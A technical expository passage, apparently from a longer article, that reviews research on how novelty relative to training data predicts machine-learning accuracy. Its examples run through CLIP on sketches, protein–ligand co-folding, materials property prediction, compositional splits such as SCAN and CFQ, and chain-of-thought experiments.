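Sketches of unrelated objects, together with the other styles, closed 70% of the gap between the lowest and highest accuracies, so most of the benefit didn't require a sketch of the tested object. But sketches of other possible answers slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned that every sketch shows one of the classes sketched in its training data. Adding sketches of cats would then bring a new sketch of a dog closer to the training data but make CLIP more likely to call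 it a cat.

Kempf and colleagues likewise attribute the small drop in the 2023 experiment to CLIP's ability to combine the remaining sketches with photographs of the missing objects. But training on some drawings in a style doesn't always let CLIP recognize other objects drawn in that style. A CLIP model trained on drawings of some classes from Quickdraw, a collection of very simple drawings, was 50.7% accurate on new drawings of those classes but only 1.7% accurate on drawings of the others. Its internal processing of Quickdraw drawings overlapped less with its processing of other styles, which may be why it couldn't apply what it had learned from photographs.

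CLIP's performance depends on which objects its training data covers, as well as which styles. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports much lower accuracy for concepts that never appear in the pretraining data than for those that do. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on images containing combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted whether CLIP would match such an image with its caption. If one object occurs 10,000 times and another 100 times, this mean is 1,000, so the rarer object lowers it sharply.

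### Other evidence from 2025

Retraining CLIP without a given style takes a lot of compute. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned an existing CLIP model to forget DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, including photographs and sketches. They trained the model not to distinguish these images from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the same fine-tuning without the forgetting step. But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by less than a point. The model seems to have forgotten something about DomainNet rather than how to recognise sketches, so this experiment only weakly supports the 2024 result.

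Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. A measure that used only images, the distance of a dataset's images from ImageNet, had a correlation of only −0.10 with performance. The correlation was −0.61 for a score of how unfamiliar the class names were, and −0.76 for the average of the two scores.

For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) wanted images that even a web-scale training set doesn't cover. They altered photographs in six ways, such as rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures or cutting them into bent vertical lines. In CLIP's features, the Fréchet distance from LAION was about 70 for these images and about 40 for an older set with blur, noise and similar corruptions. The models tested were generally less accurate on the new images, but this doesn't show that distance caused the errors, because the researchers had adjusted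 the strongest distortions until either people or a standard model could only guess. The best models, fine-tuned on ImageNet after web-scale training, matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants, so they could handle at least some distortions that are rare or absent in their training data.

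## Similarity to known molecules and materials

The CLIP experiments measured similarity with a neural network's embedding. Chemists can instead compare molecules and materials by their physical structure. Most of the structures that models learn from are public, so anyone can search them for the closest match to a new test case.

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, usually in a hollow called the *binding pocket*. Biologists call such a molecule a *ligand* and call the way it sits in the pocket its *pose*. *Co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Their training data comes mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of experimentally measured structures.

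### Similarity to known poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models on 2,600 structures that became public after 30 September 2021, when the models' training data end. For each structure in this benchmark, Runs N' Poses, they searched the older structures for the most similar one, using the score

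$$\text{similarity}=100\times\text{pocket coverage}\times\text{SuCOS}.$$

The similarity score is the product of pocket coverage and SuCOS, scaled to run from 0 to 100. Pocket coverage is the share of the test pocket that the training protein's pocket matches. SuCOS measures, from 0 to 1, how far the two ligands' poses overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. If a training structure matches 90% of the pocket and the ligands' SuCOS is 0.5, the similarity is 45. The score is high only if both parts are high, so a new pose in a familiar pocket (0.9 × 0.2) scores 18, as does a familiar pose in a new pocket (0.2 × 0.9).

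A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie less than 2 ångströms (Å) from their true positions, as a root-mean-square average, and a separate score for the contacts between ligand and protein is above 0.8. Two ångströms is a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) show in *CO-FOLDING WITH A SOUP OF REPRESENTATIONS* that the drop is large. They tested two of those models and two newer ones on 90 ligands from the lowest bin, with similarities below 20. The table compares the results with those on FoldBench, another benchmark with the same definition of success.

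| Model | FoldBench (526 poses) | Runs N' Poses, similarity below 20 (90 ligands) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

Each figure in the last column is based on only 90 ligands and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the order of the models in that column is uncertain. Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of all four models. This raised success on FoldBench by 3 to 8 points, but in the lowest bin the best combination only equalled AlphaFold3's 28.9%. The models may have the same gaps because they were trained on the same archive.

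A score for the whole benchmark can hide this weakness. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, report that their company's model produced an accurate and physically possible pose for 85.2% of cases in part of Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold3, counting the best of five attempts. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page describes a version of the benchmark without the most common ligands, in which 71% of the 2,073 structures have a similarity of 50 or more. Only 76 have a similarity below 20, so a model could fail on all of them and lose less than 4 points overall.

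Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. Part of their evidence comes from Boltz-2, a newer model trained on data up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. The extra data moved more test structures into the high-similarity bins but did not seem to help with those still dissimilar. Many successes in the low-similarity bins also involved ligands with more than 100 close chemical relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many different proteins use. With these ligands excluded, the success rate fell almost linearly as similarity decreased. A score based only on the closest match does not capture familiarity that comes from many looser matches.

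Some errors were unrelated to similarity. Of the otherwise correct predictions, 67% passed checks for physical plausibility at similarities below 50 and 72% did above 50, a difference within the margin of error. A version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints fixed most of the implausible poses, but its success still depended on similarity.

### What the similarity score requires

Unlike the distances in earlier sections, the Runs N' Poses score compares answers as well as inputs, because SuCOS uses the ligand's true pose. If the score is close to 100, copying the pose from the closest training structure would give almost the right answer. A model that copies would therefore be expected to succeed less often as the score falls. But chemists can't calculate the score for a new drug candidate until an experiment has revealed the pose, and then they no longer need the prediction. The margin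 by which weather breaks a record has the same limitation, since forecasters learn it only afterwards.

Older tests typically labeled a protein as new beforehand if it shared less than 40% of its sequence with every training protein, and AlphaFold3's validation used a limit of 85% on the chemical similarity of ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found many structures that count as new under these limits even though the training data contain a protein of the same family, with the same pocket and a ligand in nearly the same pose. These tests can therefore overestimate how well a model handles unfamiliar cases.

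Unfamiliar proteins didn't cause most of the failures either. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and 80% of its pocket with the closest training structure. The models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand in it incorrectly. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports a similar weakness on a separate benchmark, PoseBench, where co-folding models generally outperformed older methods but had difficulty with new binding poses.

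### Familiar proteins and familiar ligands

Some co-folding models also predict *affinity*, the strength with which a ligand binds. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) asked in *MIRAGE* whether accuracy at this task depends on how familiar the protein is or on how familiar the ligand is. They measured the protein's familiarity by its *family support* $S$, the number of structures from the same protein family in PDBbind, a public collection of complexes with measured affinities. The count includes the test structure, so a protein without relatives has a support of 1. They measured the ligand's familiarity by its chemical similarity to the nearest other ligand in the collection.

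They calculated the Pearson correlation $r$ between predicted and measured affinities at each level of support, and took the difference between the two ends:

$$G=r(S\ge 301)-r(S=1).$$

The analysis includes only affinities within one fixed range, because affinities vary more in large families, and greater variation alone tends to raise a correlation. The table gives the results for Nesso-1, a co-folding model built for affinity prediction, and four simpler methods on the same 2,147 complexes.

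| Method | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | +0.446 |
| Random forest, trained without the test protein's family | −0.082 |
| Average of similar ligands, without the test protein's family | −0.035 |
| gnina (neural network that scores a given pose) | +0.067 |
| smina (conventional formula that scores a given pose) | +0.130 |

The random forest did no better on large families, so Nesso-1's gap probably isn't due to their affinities being easier to predict. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues sorted the complexes by both family support and ligand similarity, Nesso-1's correlation rose from about 0.1 at the lowest family support to about 0.5 at the highest, with no similar rise as ligand similarity increased.

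The gap was 0.49 among proteins whose exact sequence occurs only once in the collection, so it does not come from repeated tests of identical proteins. Boltz-2 showed a gap in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker because only 373 of its predictions could be included in the comparison. When every family had equal weight, its gap was no longer clearly different from zero.

A model can achieve a fairly high correlation just by recognising the protein's family. A predictor that gave every ligand the average affinity for its protein's family reached a correlation of 0.564 on a random division of the data, close to the 0.588 that the co-folding models reached on the pooled data. A chemist could not use such a predictor to find out which of two ligands binds more strongly to the same protein.

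On families with a support of 5 or less, the random forest had a correlation of 0.411 and Nesso-1 had 0.324. In another test, on 643 compounds and a single protein with few public relatives, ranking compounds by molecular weight gave a Spearman correlation of 0.469 with measured affinities, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. One protein is too few for a general conclusion, but most drug projects concern one protein at a time.

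These findings seem to conflict with Runs N' Poses, where models failed on familiar proteins, but the tasks differ. The family's average affinity is often a reasonable guess for a new ligand, but no average pose would suit every ligand in a family. The measures of ligand familiarity also differ, since two chemically similar molecules may sit in a pocket in different ways. The axis of similarity that matters for affinity therefore may not matter for poses.

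*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested different ligands with a single enzyme and reported that co-folding models can reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in their training data. Three models put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 90% to 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. This criterion is lenient because a ligand that is upside down in the right place can meet it. Still, the results suggest that a chemically new ligand is not necessarily a hard case if the protein suits the model.

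### Difficulty and missing information

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tested pose prediction on 50 proteins without relatives in PDBbind and 50 from large families. Smina serves as a check on difficulty because its formula was not fitted to the test families during the experiment. It found the right pose for 62% of the isolated proteins and 86% of those from large families, so the isolated proteins were harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. SigmaDock, a neural network that received the same protein structures as smina, found the right pose for 52% and 80%. This gap is only slightly larger than smina's, so not all of it can be attributed to SigmaDock's training data. DiffDock-L, another network, had a wider gap, with 18% and 54%.

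Boltz-2 normally receives a protein's sequence along with an alignment of related sequences from many species. Without the alignment, it succeeded on 2% of the isolated proteins and 66% of those from large families. With it, success rose to 46% on the isolated proteins and stayed at 66% on those from large families. The model, its training data and the test proteins were the same in both runs, so the distances from the training data were too. Much of the apparent effect of distance came from missing information in the input, which the model could compensate for only in families it had learned about.

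Family support is a proxy for how well a model's training data covers a family. It counts structures in one public collection up to 2019, and outsiders can't reconstruct a company's proprietary training set. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues accept that their study design can't separate memorisation from other kinds of difficulty that vary between families.

### Agreement between repeated predictions

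A co-folding model starts from random noise, so it can produce a different pose each time it runs. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, used this to judge predictions without any reference to the training data. They took 25 predicted poses for each case and measured how far each pose lay from the three closest of the others. Let $c_i$ be the average of these three distances for pose $i$, with any distance above 2 Å counted as 2 Å. Their CORE Score is then

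$$\text{CORE}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\Big(1-\frac{c_i}{2}\Big).$$

A pose whose three neighbours lie at 0.2, 0.4 and 3 Å has $c_i=(0.2+0.4+2)/3\approx 0.87$, so it contributes about 0.57 to the average. The score is 1 if all 25 poses are identical and 0 if no pose has another within 2 Å.

Broster and colleagues compared several measures on the Runs N' Poses structures, using seven co-folding models. The AUC here indicates how well each measure separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

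| Measure | Requires the true pose | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CORE Score | no | 0.866 |
| Average distance between the 25 poses | no | 0.848 |
| Runs N' Poses similarity | yes | 0.771 |
| Model's own confidence in the contact between protein and ligand | no | 0.757 |

Similarity predicted success less well than agreement did, even though similarity uses the true pose. Similarity measures that chemists can calculate in advance did worse still, and protein sequence similarity was the least informative. These measures still had some predictive value. The models got 80.8% of cases right in the tenth whose ligands were chemically closest to a training ligand, and 24.9% in the most distant tenth. The corresponding figures for the CORE Score were 96.1% and 5.8%.

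Agreement and similarity are correlated (Spearman correlation of 0.50), but some cases score high on one and low on the other. 82% of predictions were correct in the 205 cases with high agreement and low similarity, compared with 31% in the 212 cases with low agreement and high similarity. For one test structure with a similarity of 4.6, every model got all 25 poses right. For another with a similarity of 90.2, four of the six models tested produced no correct pose.

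Broster and colleagues designed the CORE Score after noticing that large, tight groups of poses in these same predictions were usually correct. The score therefore partly describes the data it was tested on, and its AUC may be somewhat too high. The plain average distance between poses needed no such tuning and did almost as well, so the main result doesn't depend on the tuning.

Unlike any distance from the training data, agreement has the advantage of being specific to the model. Models with the same training data have the same similarity score for a given structure, even if one succeeds and another fails. However, measuring agreement requires many runs for each case, and the result doesn't show which new training data would help.

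A model can also repeat the same mistake 25 times. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) found that Boltz-2 tends to predict protein shapes close to those in its training data. The paper also cites studies in which co-folding models kept a memorised pose after mutations had disrupted the pocket. A few mutations barely change a protein's sequence, so any similarity calculated from the inputs would stay high. The repeated predictions would probably agree as well, and either measure would mislead a chemist who relied on it.

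### Leaving out a chemical element

Public databases also exist for solid materials. Researchers often test a model on materials that are new in some recognisable way, such as those containing an element absent from the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined how hard such tests were for the models of the time. They predicted *formation energy*, the energy change when a material forms from its elements, using three databases that ranged in size from 76,000 to about a million materials.

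In each task, they removed one group of materials from the training data, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the removed group. The group might be every material containing magnesium, every material containing any element from one row of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. Together, the groups and databases gave more than 700 tasks.

Most of the tasks were easy. On one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 (1 is a perfect prediction) in 85% of the tasks that left an element out of the training data. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so in 68%. ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 in all the tasks that left out a type of crystal symmetry.

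The reason is that these models represent an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. Chlorine lies between fluorine and bromine in its column, so a model trained without chlorine can estimate how its compounds behave from the compounds of its neighbours. Generalising to an unseen symmetry is even easier, because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another class. Removing every cubic crystal therefore leaves many almost identical structures in the training data.

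LLM-Prop, a language model that reads written descriptions of crystals, performed worst on most of the tasks that left an element out of training, although it did well on ordinary test materials. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as a separate token and has no information that chlorine resembles bromine. If so, materials containing the missing element are much closer to the training data for ALIGNN than for LLM-Prop, and a distance computed from the materials alone could not be right for both models.

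The models did badly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Some of this failure is less serious than it looks, because $R^2$ penalises a constant error heavily:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

If the true energies $y_i$ are −3, −2 and −1 and the predictions $\hat y_i$ are −2, −1 and 0, then $R^2=1-3/2=-0.5$, although the predictions rank the materials perfectly. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds in this way, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. For hydrogen compounds, the correlation was 0.7.

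### Statistical and representational novelty

Li and colleagues use these results to distinguish two meanings of "out-of-distribution". A test set is *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as the elements present, is distributed differently than in the training data. It is *representationally* out-of-distribution if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation space. All 700 tasks are statistically out-of-distribution, but most of their test materials lie inside that region.

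To find the occupied region, they reduced each material's representation to a point on a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. In its simplest form, the estimate places a smooth bump of width $h$ on each of the $N$ training points $x_i$ and averages their heights at the test point $x$:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big).$$

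A test material with a density below 0.001 counted as outside.

| Removed from training | Test materials inside the training region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | good overall |
| Fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | good overall |
| Magnesium | 76% | much lower $R^2$ outside than inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | $R^2$ above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | $R^2$ of 0.8 inside, much lower outside |

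*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presented success on the test with materials of five or more elements as an ability that emerges in large models trained on a lot of data. Li and colleagues argue that the test mostly measured interpolation, since 92% of the test materials lay inside the training region. ALIGNN's error on these materials was lower than on randomly chosen materials with fewer elements. A model can learn nearly everything it needs to make predictions about such materials from simpler ones, even though five or more elements sounds like a big step to a chemist.

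Density separated good predictions from bad ones on average, but it was much less reliable for individual materials, and some in dense regions still had large errors. The two-dimensional map may be partly responsible, since flattening a high-dimensional space inevitably distorts some distances. The percentages also depend on the threshold of 0.001.

The density estimate doesn't use the model's errors on the test materials, so it isn't circular. But for ALIGNN it comes from the network's own embedding, which raises the same problem as using CLIP to measure similarity for CLIP. The 93% for the fifth row doesn't have this problem, because Li and colleagues computed it from a fixed list of chemical and structural properties, which requires no trained model.

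Whether test materials lie inside the training region also affects how much additional data helps. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, enlarging a training set of materials without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million multiplied the error by five, because the model increasingly overestimated the compounds' energies. Improvement on the first test therefore does not imply that more data will improve predictions for hydrogen compounds.

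## New combinations of familiar parts

A material made of five elements can be new to a model even if its training data includes each element in simpler materials. Sentences can be new in the same way. Someone who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice" without having heard the two words together.

A *compositional split* tests whether a model can do this. It divides a dataset so that the test set combines parts seen in training in ways not seen in training. SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, pairs commands in simple English with the actions that carry them out. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "walk left" becomes TURN-LEFT WALK. In simplified form, one of its splits looks like this:

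| Verb | Alone | With "twice" | With "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | training | training | training |
| run | training | training | training |
| jump | training | test | test |

Every word in "jump twice" occurs in the training data, but the pairing does not.

### Atoms, compounds and their divergences

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of how new the combinations in a test set are. They used datasets that a program generates from a fixed list of rules, so they knew which rules had produced each example. An *atom* is a single rule, such as the one that supplies the verb "jump". A *compound* is a group of rules applied together, such as those that produce "jump twice". In a good test of new combinations, the training and test sets have nearly the same mix of atoms but very different compounds. If the atoms differed too,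 a model might fail merely because some words were rare in training.

Keysers and colleagues compare frequencies with the *Chernoff coefficient*. If item $k$ has share $p_k$ in the training set and $q_k$ in the test set, the coefficient is

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The *atom divergence* $D_A$ and *compound divergence* $D_C$ are

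$$D_A=1-C_{0.5}\ \text{(computed on atoms)},\qquad D_C=1-C_{0.1}\ \text{(computed on compounds)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the training and test sets have equal influence. With $\alpha=0.1$, a compound's exact share of the training set matters little as long as it isn't zero. Keysers and colleagues chose this value for compounds because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training than how often.

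Suppose there are only two compounds, "walk twice" and "jump twice". If they make up 90% and 10% of the training set but 10% and 90% of the test set, the coefficient with $\alpha=0.1$ is

$$0.9^{0.1}\times 0.1^{0.9}+0.1^{0.1}\times 0.9^{0.9}\approx 0.125+0.722=0.847,$$

so the compound divergence is about 0.15. The table adds two other cases, and shows what $\alpha=0.5$ would give.

| Training: walk twice / jump twice | Test: walk twice / jump twice | Divergence, α = 0.1 | Divergence, α = 0.5 |
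|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100% / 0% | 10% / 90% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 10% / 90% | 100% / 0% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Removing the last few examples of "jump twice" from training raises the compound divergence from 0.15 to 0.87. The third row reverses the second, so that the training set has a compound that the test set lacks. The divergence is much lower but still above zero, even though this change seems harmless.

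Real examples contain many overlapping compounds, so Keysers and colleagues give little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting both. An algorithm creates a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one example at a time, choosing the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. A *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

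### Accuracy on CFQ and SCAN

Keysers and colleagues also built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into a database query. It might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then have to translate "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

They trained three kinds of network from scratch, on about 96,000 examples for CFQ and 8,000 for SCAN. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. The other two were the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a variant of it.

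| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The MCD splits have compound divergences of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues also made splits with lower divergences, in steps of 0.1, and accuracy fell as the divergence rose. On SCAN, which has 38 rules compared with CFQ's 443, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2. Compound divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88 with accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples had an $R^2$ of 0.11 to 0.22.

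One can calculate compound divergence from the examples and their rules before training any model, which makes it a predictive measure. It also detects a change that is hard to see in other ways. Random samples of CFQ questions from the two halves of an MCD split look much alike, and their word frequencies would differ little.

The measure is less informative about splits with similar divergences. The three MCD splits of CFQ have compound divergences of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.70, but the networks scored 29% to 37% on the first and, as their averages over all three imply, below 14% on average on the other two. A split that put the longest queries in the test set had a compound divergence of only 0.18, yet accuracy on it was lower than the general trend would suggest. Keysers and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length and a slightly higher atom divergence.

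### Questions written by people

Nobody has a list of the rules that produce ordinary English, so the method doesn't work directly on questions that people write. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by looking only at the formal query that each question should produce. In queries about geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. To make their *target maximum compound divergence* (TMCD) splits, they first divide the data at random. An algorithm then swaps examples between the training and test sets to increase the compound divergence, while keeping at least one occurrence of every atom in training.

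This limit on atoms is weaker than the original one. It would allow a split in which "river" occurred once in training and in half of the test queries, and a model could then fail because it had barely learned the word. The measure also doesn't account for how people phrase their questions. A new query would raise the divergence even if the question used familiar wording, but unfamiliar wording for a familiar query would not.

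Shaw and colleagues found that success on SCAN was a poor predictor of success on questions written by people. They combined grammar rules learned from the training data with T5, a pretrained language model that answers when the rules produce nothing. In eight tests on SCAN and a set of geography questions, this hybrid had an average rank of 1 among five methods. T5 alone was the best of the earlier methods, with an average rank of 2.9.

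The low scores of 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. By 2020, several specialised networks had scored 100% on multiple SCAN splits, although large pretrained models still failed most of them. In 2022, Patel and colleagues brought ordinary Transformers close to 100% on the "jump" split just by adding more verbs to the training data. In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained language models easily handled a sentence structure that small Transformers had failed on in COGS, a dataset similar to SCAN.

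This success doesn't show that the pretrained models can handle structures absent from their pretraining data, because that data probably included this one. For the same reason, the compound divergence between SCAN's training and test sets is a poor measure of what is new to a pretrained model, whose pretraining text presumably contains many phrases like "jump twice". Calculating a meaningful value would require breaking all of that text into atoms and compounds.

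### When accuracy rises with divergence

The effect of adding verbs suggests that a model's success depends on the variety of its training data as well as on what is missing from it. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) tested this idea in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They use *type diversity* to mean the number of ways a grammar can build one type of expression. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built in the same way, while "a cat on a mat" is built in another.

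In one experiment, Moisio and colleagues used COGS, in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in the training data, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but no examples with the tested kind as a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

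| Added to the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new in kind | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The model in the first row trained on 60% more sentences than the original dataset contains, all of the original kinds, so more data alone doesn't explain the gains. Adding verb tenses doesn't make noun phrases more varied, and the gain from it was smaller than the variation between training runs. That variation was large, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses, so the size of the gain from any single addition is uncertain.

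Moisio and colleagues then compared type diversity with compound divergence. They created 120 versions of SCAN's training set, all but one of about the same size, and kept the test set fixed. To test the held-out verb "jump", they added to the training data up to 90 invented verbs, such as "qwert", that behave like ordinary ones. They also held out two patterns, one for combining a verb with a direction and one for repeating and reordering three phrases, and added other patterns of each type. In each case, accuracy rose with variety, from about 0–3% to about 60–90%.

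Both divergences rose too, so accuracy increased with the quantity that was supposed to make the task harder.

| Held out | Average correlation of accuracy with compound divergence | With atom divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A verb | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| A pattern for a verb and a direction | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| A pattern for three phrases | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The figure of 0.94 is an average over 24 settings. Each setting appears to contain only five training sets, with 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 added verbs. Adding verbs raised both accuracy and divergence, so these correlations don't mean that divergence itself helps a model.

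The same compound divergence can result from either a harder test or more varied training data. Suppose the test set has a single compound, which makes up 10% of the training set. The divergence is $1-0.1^{0.1}\approx 0.21$. If researchers add enough other compounds to the training set that this one's share falls to 1%, the divergence rises to $1-0.01^{0.1}\approx 0.37$, even though the test hasn't changed. Keysers and colleagues increased the divergence mostly by separating compounds, so that more of those in the test set were missing from training.

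Keysers and colleagues could answer that their claim is about different ways of splitting one dataset. Moisio and colleagues changed the language by adding rules, and a relation that holds between splits need not hold between languages. Keysers and colleagues could also object that atom divergence rose in the new experiments, whereas their method keeps it very low. This objection is less convincing, because they found that differences in atoms generally lowered accuracy. The higher atom divergence should therefore have worked against the rise in accuracy that Moisio and colleagues observed.

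Another answer would be to let $\alpha$ approach 0 in the formula. Compound divergence then becomes the share of the test set's compounds that never occur in training, so extra training compounds no longer affect it. This would remove the contradiction, but the measure would have the same value for 0 added verbs as for 90, even though accuracy on "jump" is very different in the two cases. The ratio $\rho$ of Aaronson and colleagues would also stay at 0, because none of the training sets contain "jump" in a longer command. To predict accuracy here, a measure would have to include how much the model learns about verbs in general from the rest of the training data.

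But more variety can lower accuracy. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 verbs, accuracy on "jump" was 93%, but it fell to 76% when they also added 90 patterns for combining a verb with a direction. In a training set of fixed size, each addition leaves fewer examples of everything else.

### New combinations of reasoning steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that it works only for problems close to the training data. They trained small models from scratch in an artificial setting called DataAlchemy so that they would know exactly what the training data contained.

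Each problem is a short string of letters and a list of operations. The first operation, F1, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the second, F2, moves the first letter to the end. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate step NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a bound on the model's average loss on test problems, $R_{\text{test}}$. If no single loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

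$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to any one event. Because $\Delta$ compares problems together with their answers, it would also reflect concept shift.

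The bound isn't informative about the experiments. If every test problem uses a combination of operations that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the limit on the loss is at least $2B$, twice the highest possible loss. This limit is the same whether the combinations are slightly or completely new. An upper bound also can't show that a model must fail. Finally, the last term is valid only for a model chosen without looking at the $n$ examples, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on them.

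Their novelty score for tasks is more informative. For a string of letters $a_0,\dots,a_{l-1}$ and operations $f_1,\dots,f_k$, it is

$$T=w_1\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\mathbb 1[a_i\notin E_i]+w_2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb 1[f_j\notin F]+w_3\,\mathbb 1[(f_1,\dots,f_k)\notin S].$$

$E_i$ contains the letters seen at position $i$ in training, $F$ the operations seen, and $S$ the sequences of operations seen. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive, and each $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score counts the new letters, operations and sequences in a problem. In the table, all weights are 1 and all letters are familiar. Edit distance measures how much of the model's output would have to change to make it correct.

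| Training | Test | Novelty score | Fully correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 2 | 0% | 0.17 |
| F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 3 | 0% | 0.30 |

The novelty score orders the four cases correctly by edit distance, as it would with any positive weights. It doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct, because accuracy is already almost zero at the first step.

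The last two rows are also unfair tests, because training only on F1 gives a model no information about what F2 means. A person given the same examples would fail too. The second row is the important result because its training examples show what both operations do, and a person could work out from them how to apply F2 twice. The model wrote the correct intermediate step every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

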